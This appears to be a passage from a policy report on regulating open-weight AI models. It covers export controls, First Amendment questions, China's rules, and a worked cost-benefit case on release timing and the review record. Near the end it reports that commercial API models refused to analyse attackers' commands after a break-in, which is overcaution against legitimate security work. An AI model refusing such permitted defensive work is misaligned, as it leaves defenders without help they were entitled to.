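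The day after the directive, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 with open weights and advertised that companies anywhere could download it. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. This conclusion is too strong for hacking, where AISI found GLM-5.2 only about as capable as Anthropic's models from some months earlier. It is more convincing for ordinary business use, where many customers could manage with a slightly weaker model.

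Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* that controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods. Chips are physical, and few companies can make the best ones. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

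On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its chip export controls. A company now needs a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in China, wherever the data centre is (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

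A chip rule might slow Chinese developers down, which would give defenders more time but do nothing about Kimi K3 itself. It could also make open release more attractive to them, because a developer with too few chips to serve its customers can publish the weights and let other companies run the model.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

An American law requiring permission to publish weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

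The nearest precedents on whether the First Amendment protects publishing weights concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer could argue that researchers likewise publish weights to share their work and let others examine it. The government could reply that people read source code but not trillions of numbers, and that most people who download weights do so to run them.

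Even if model weights are speech, the government may be able to regulate their function. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the law was aimed at what the program did. By that reasoning, a rule based on whether a model can write working cyberattack code would be much easier to defend than one based on the political opinions in its output.

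A licence requirement raises a further problem because it stops publication in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and prove its case in a prompt court review. A licensing office for weights could work the same way. For example, it might have 30 days to refuse a release and then have to show a judge the test results that justified the refusal. This would add little to the work a competent office should already be doing.

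A ban on Chinese models would affect Americans' right to receive information from abroad, which the Supreme Court recognised in a 1965 case about foreign mail. In 2025, the court nevertheless upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, relying mainly on the risk that China would collect users' data. That reason applies well to a Chinese API but poorly to weights that an American company runs on its own machines, because those machines need not send anything to China.

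### China's support for openness and its demand for control

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for countries to encourage open source, then said that AI must remain secure and controllable. Chinese regulations have long given development and security equal emphasis, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them. Webster therefore disagrees with observers who concluded that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risk.

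So far, the benefits seem to have prevailed. Open models put Chinese technology into workplaces around the world, help start-ups attract money and staff, and undercut expensive American services. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the government's mind, because Chinese platforms already check users' identities and monitor their posts. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger. If so, Beijing might eventually restrict open models as they keep getting better at hacking.

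China's draft export controls of October 2026 go some way towards such a system. The commerce ministry said they were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malware on its own. According to AsiaOne, the draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports and exempts technology already in the public domain. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the licences for open-source releases as automatic and reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed a registration process for open release and overseas licensing.

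These details make the loss of access that CNAS fears less immediate. But even an automatic licence gives the government a record of each release and a procedure that it could later make stricter. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters have had to register certain transfers since the draft came out. A foreign company that depends on Chinese models should keep copies of the versions it uses and watch for the final rules, since the exemption for public technology doesn't guarantee that the next version will be public.

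### A ban, a licence, tests or duties on hosts

The four main proposals differ in whom they can reach and how much lawful use they would prevent.

| Measure | Whom can a government enforce it against? | Main cost | Effect on lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a published model | Companies, but hardly any private users | Dearer AI and weaker competition | Large |
| Licence before publication | Developers within its reach | Delay, expert staff and court cases | Large if the office refuses often |
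| Mandatory tests | Developers within its reach | The tests, and some delay | Small if weaker models are exempt |
| Duties on hosts | Large platforms and cloud companies | Reviewing files and complaints | Small, apart from mistaken removals |

A ban does worst because the people who pose the least danger are the most likely to comply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese model saves American businesses $1 billion a year, and that a ban leads 95% of those businesses but only 5% of criminals to stop using it. The ban costs businesses $950 million a year and prevents 5% of the harm criminals do with the model, so it is worthwhile only if the total harm exceeds $19 billion a year. There is a better case for a ban limited to the military, since a hidden flaw there could be disastrous and the government knows who its suppliers are.

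Requiring a licence can prevent a dangerous release, which no measure taken after publication can do. But it also requires officials to judge difficult evidence quickly, and they may refuse too often because the public will blame them for a disaster but not for a useful model that never appeared. The case for licensing is strongest for the few models whose test results suggest they could cause catastrophic harm.

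Mandatory tests interfere less, but they accomplish little unless somebody can block the release of a model that fails. The British and American governments both tested Kimi K3, but neither had authority over its release. Much of the cost of testing is the same for every developer, so a $3 million set of tests would add 1% to the cost of a $300 million project and 30% to that of a $10 million one. Starting with a short screening test would reduce that cost. DeepSeek-V3 fell below the EU's compute threshold, which suggests that a threshold alone would miss some dangerous models.

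Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation is possible, at least against biological weapons, because China would suffer from them too. AsiaOne reports that in September the US and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI. This falls far short of shared tests, but evaluators can use the channel to send a warning before a developer uploads a model's weights.

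Until there is such an agreement, governments could partly substitute for it by regulating hosting platforms. The United States or the EU could require Hugging Face to ask for test results before it lists a highly capable model, wherever the developer is, and to remove dangerous derivatives promptly. Determined users would turn to foreign platforms or file-sharing networks, as they did with LLaMA, so the rule would mainly reduce casual misuse. The duty should be narrow. If Hugging Face scanned 2.1 million repositories with a filter that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless ones, it would get about 2,100 false alarms. Checking only the most capable models and their descendants would produce few enough for people to review by hand.

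## Choosing an arrangement: a worked case

Developers can usually release a model legally in several ways. The case below works through the choice for one imaginary model. All figures are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars unless stated otherwise.

The model is good at writing software and therefore at hacking. Its developer already sells it through an API, has tested it with the safeguards removed, and has found no danger serious enough to rule out publishing the weights. A rival will publish an equally capable open-weight model in five months. That timing is plausible because open models trail closed ones in hacking by about half a year.

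Keeping the model behind the API until the rival's release is the baseline, so it scores zero. Any other option scores the benefits it adds minus the harm it adds. Benefits and harm count only until month five, because from then on anyone can download an equal model whatever the developer does.

### The best delay

Publishing the weights adds benefits of 20 a month, mostly from cheaper services and from research that an API doesn't permit. It also adds harm, because criminals can run the model without the developer's filters. This harm starts at 40 a month and falls by about 22% a month, to 40e^(−0.25*t*) after *t* months, as software makers fix flaws and users install the fixes. The fixes continue whether or not the weights are public, so a later release causes less harm per month.

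If the developer publishes after *d* months, the net benefit up to the rival's release is

20(5 − *d*) − 160(e^(−0.25*d*) − e^(−1.25)).

The first part is 20 for each remaining month. The second adds up the falling harm over the same months (160 is 40 divided by 0.25, and 1.25 is 0.25 times 5).

The developer should wait as long as publication would add more than 20 a month in harm, and publish when 40e^(−0.25*d*) = 20. Solving for *d* gives ln(40/20)/0.25, or about 2.8 months, where ln is the natural logarithm.

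| Delay in months | Added benefits | Added harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 114.2 | −14.2 |
| 1 | 80.0 | 78.8 | +1.2 |
| 2 | 60.0 | 51.2 | +8.8 |
| 2.8 | 44.5 | 34.2 | +10.4 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 13.0 | +7.0 |
| 5 (API until the rival's release) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Publishing now loses about 14, and publishing after 2.8 months gains about 10. Missing that date by three weeks in either direction reduces the gain by less than 2, while mistakes about the defenders or the rival reduce it by much more.

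| Assumption | Publish now | Publish after 2.8 months | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | −14 | +10 | Publish after 2.8 months |
| Defenders prepare twice as fast | +27 | +31 | Publish after 1.4 months (+39) |
| Defenders prepare half as fast | −49 | −10 | API until the rival's release |
| Defenders do not prepare | −100 | −45 | API until the rival's release |
| The rival publishes after two months | −23 | Too late to matter | API until the rival's release |

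A rival's approaching release does not necessarily make a developer's own release harmless. In this case, publishing now is worse if the rival releases its model after two months rather than five. An open release does net harm in its early months and net good in its later ones, so an early rival release removes only the later benefit.

### Whether defenders will use the time

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the contest between attacker and defender during such a delay as a game. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker needs only a working exploit. If both receive the same new model at once, the attacker keeps the advantage of having fewer steps to complete. Withholding the model from both doesn't help the defender either, and the defender gains most from having the better model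 first.

An ordinary API may therefore do little for defenders during the 2.8 months, because criminals can open accounts too. The developer should give vetted defenders more access than it gives the public. Mozilla, for example, used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 Firefox vulnerabilities while the model was not on general sale. Landolt and colleagues used a panel of language models to estimate what each side can do, so their evidence for the size of the effect is weak, but the mechanism is convincing.

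Even with early access, defenders may not finish in time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Its illustrative rates imply that defenders take 4.8 months on average and attackers 12.6. At those rates, defenders with 2.8 months of early access succeed about 40% of the time, and even with unlimited early access they succeed only 72% of the time.

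This is a good reason not to fix the date in advance. Publishing after 2.8 months gains 10 if defenders have prepared as expected and loses 45 if they have done nothing, so a developer that commits to the date must be at least 81% sure that they will be prepared. If the chance is only 50%, committing loses 17 on average, while checking first and publishing only if the repairs are in place gains 5.

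### Waiting in order to learn

The developer may also wait because it doesn't yet know how dangerous the model is. In a second version of the case, suppose that publishing adds benefits of 30 a month and a constant harm of either 10 or 40 a month, with equal probability. One month of testing with vetted users will reveal which.

The average harm is 25 a month, so publishing now has an expected value of 5 a month for five months, or 25 in total. A developer that tests first has four months left. If the harm is 10 a month, it publishes and gains 20 a month, or 80 in total. If the harm is 40 a month, it stays with the API and gains nothing. Testing first is therefore worth 40 on average, 15 more than publishing now.

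Economists worked out this argument for forests and roads. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

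Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the comparison in a form that fits this case. Someone who decides now about months two to five has to use the average of +80 and −40, which is 20. Someone who decides after the test can take the better option, 80 or 0, for an average of 40. The information is therefore worth 20. Getting it means giving up the first month's expected gain of 5, which leaves 15.

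The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that waiting has this value only if there is uncertainty, the step is irreversible and the delay provides new information. If the vetted users learned nothing, the month's delay would be a loss of 5. For waiting to be better on average than publishing now, the test must take less than 2.5 months, and a one-month test must give the right answer more than 75% of the time (assuming it is equally accurate for both levels of harm).

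The spread of possible harm matters as well as the average, which is 25 in every row here.

| Possible monthly harm | Publish now | Test for a month first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or 30 | 25 | 20 |
| 10 or 40 | 25 | 40 |
| 5 or 45 | 25 | 50 |

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes the same point about companies that adopt AI. More uncertainty leaves the expected value of full deployment unchanged but can raise the value of a small trial, so it is a reason to experiment and not just to hold back. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing. It calls the 2023 open letter for a pause in giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, partly because people learned a great deal from continued scaling. Vetted testing lets a developer learn by doing while it can still withdraw the model.

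Delay can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD gives the example of global warming, where waiting for better science avoids wasted spending but lets the warming continue. A developer that waits may permanently lose customers to another model. The OECD also describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the value of waiting mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. A developer may likewise find a better estimate of the harm more useful than a more elaborate calculation of the value of waiting.

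### The developer's best choice and society's

The first version of the case, in which harm falls, left out administration, hold-up and uncompensated harm, all discussed in earlier sections.

Preparing the release costs 3, and follow-up work then costs 1 a month. The developer keeps its API running, so it saves nothing on monitoring. While the API is the only source of the model, customers spend 1 a month on backup arrangements in case the developer exploits their dependence. They can stop this spending once several hosts offer the same weights. A price rise itself would not count as a cost to society, because the developer gains what the customer loses.

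Now suppose one of two companies owns the model. A cloud company would gain 8 a month from publishing, because extra cloud sales would more than replace its lost API profits. A company that sells only API access would lose 6 a month. The benefit of 20 already includes these changes in profit. Either company would expect to pay for 10% of the harm under the liability rules.

| | Publish now | Publish after 2.8 months |
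|---|---|---|
| Added benefits | +100.0 | +44.5 |
| Customers' savings on standby arrangements | +5.0 | +2.2 |
| Administration | −8.0 | −5.2 |
| Added harm | −114.2 | −34.2 |
| **Total for society** | **−17.2** | **+7.4** |
| Total for the cloud company | +20.6 | +9.2 |
| Total for the API company | −49.4 | −22.0 |

(Rounding explains a difference of 0.1 in the second column.)

The cloud company does best by publishing now, although society loses 17. Society would gain 7 if the API company released its model after 2.8 months, but the company does best by never publishing before its rival.

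Research on other decisions has found the same kind of error as the cloud company's. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* shows that private investors develop land or other resources more than is best for society when the development is irreversible and damages the environment. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) finds that firms deploy too much capable AI when outsiders bear part of the loss from a security breach. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* also describes the API company's error. A developer may restrict access too much if it profits from the restriction and doesn't count what defenders lose.

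Making the cloud company pay for all the harm would overcorrect, because the company would then never publish first. Full liability can overcorrect with any free release. After follow-up costs, the company keeps 7 of the 20 a month in benefits, or 35%. It would therefore choose the 2.8-month delay if it also paid for 35% of the harm, but a court is unlikely to know that share.

Coase's argument about bargaining suggests that others could pay the API company to publish after 2.8 months. Publishing then would cost the company 22 and bring everyone else a combined 29, so any payment between those figures could leave both sides better off. A government or a group of large customers might buy the release this way. They would have to agree on who pays, and the payment would need to compensate likely victims as well as please the customers.

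### The record a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer can't judge the decision from the final figure, so before the upload the developer should write down what it compared and why it chose as it did. For the first version of the case, the record might look like this.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Alternatives considered | API until the rival's release, publication now, publication after 2.8 months and a gated download, with the reason for rejecting each |
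| Evidence | A range for every figure, the tests or reports behind it, and which figures are guesses |
| Who approved | Names, dates and objections, and what each person stood to gain from the release |
| Who bears the loss | The developer pays for about 10% of the harm and others bear the rest, with an account of who they are and how they could claim |
| What would change the decision | Unfinished repairs at 2.8 months, a new date for the rival's release, or a test result outside the expected range |

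The evidence should cover each group of people separately. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends estimating each group's chance of having an equivalent model with and without the release. In one of its examples, 82% of skilled attackers would still lack a substitute after a year, but only 22% of defenders would. Publishing would give the attackers about 3.7 times as much added capability as the defenders. Amateurs, who have hardly any other way to get such a model, gain almost its full capability. Tse and colleagues advise developers to report wider uncertainty for open weights than for the same model behind an API, because nobody knows how long the safeguards will last.

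The last entry needs observable events. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, the removal of safeguards, and a failure to deploy promised protection. Tse and colleagues add any material change to the model's training data, architecture, tools or abilities as an agent. For a developer with DeepSeek's tiers, a rival's release can also change which rules apply. These events can stop a release only if someone checks for them before the upload.

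The reviewer should also ask how the answer would change if the figures changed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 8% of the combinations when the assumptions had narrow ranges and in 32% when the ranges were wide. A developer could therefore make its preferred policy look safer by choosing the ranges.

Several other errors leave traces in the record.

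| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Treating the API as harmless | The record has no figures for misuse, theft or mistaken refusals under the API |
| Counting harm or benefits that the rival's release would bring anyway | The totals continue past month five |
| Saying that a rival will publish anyway | There is no date for the rival's release, or no evidence for the date |
| Using an average where the outcomes differ | There is one figure for harm and no plan for a bad result |
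| Waiting without doing anything | There is a release date, but no named defenders, repairs or tests |
| Presenting the developer's profit as a public benefit | Higher prices or extra cloud sales appear among society's gains |
| Leaving out rare disasters | All the harm is a steady monthly amount |

Mistaken refusals by API models can matter a lot. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the July 2026 break-in because commercial API models had refused to analyse the attackers' commands.

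A small chance of disaster can reverse the result. If publishing after 2.8 months added a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion loss, the expected loss would be $10 million, almost the entire $10.4 million gain from choosing the best delay. The remaining $0.4 million would not cover the $3 million cost of preparing the release, so society would be better off if the developer kept the model behind its API until the rival published.
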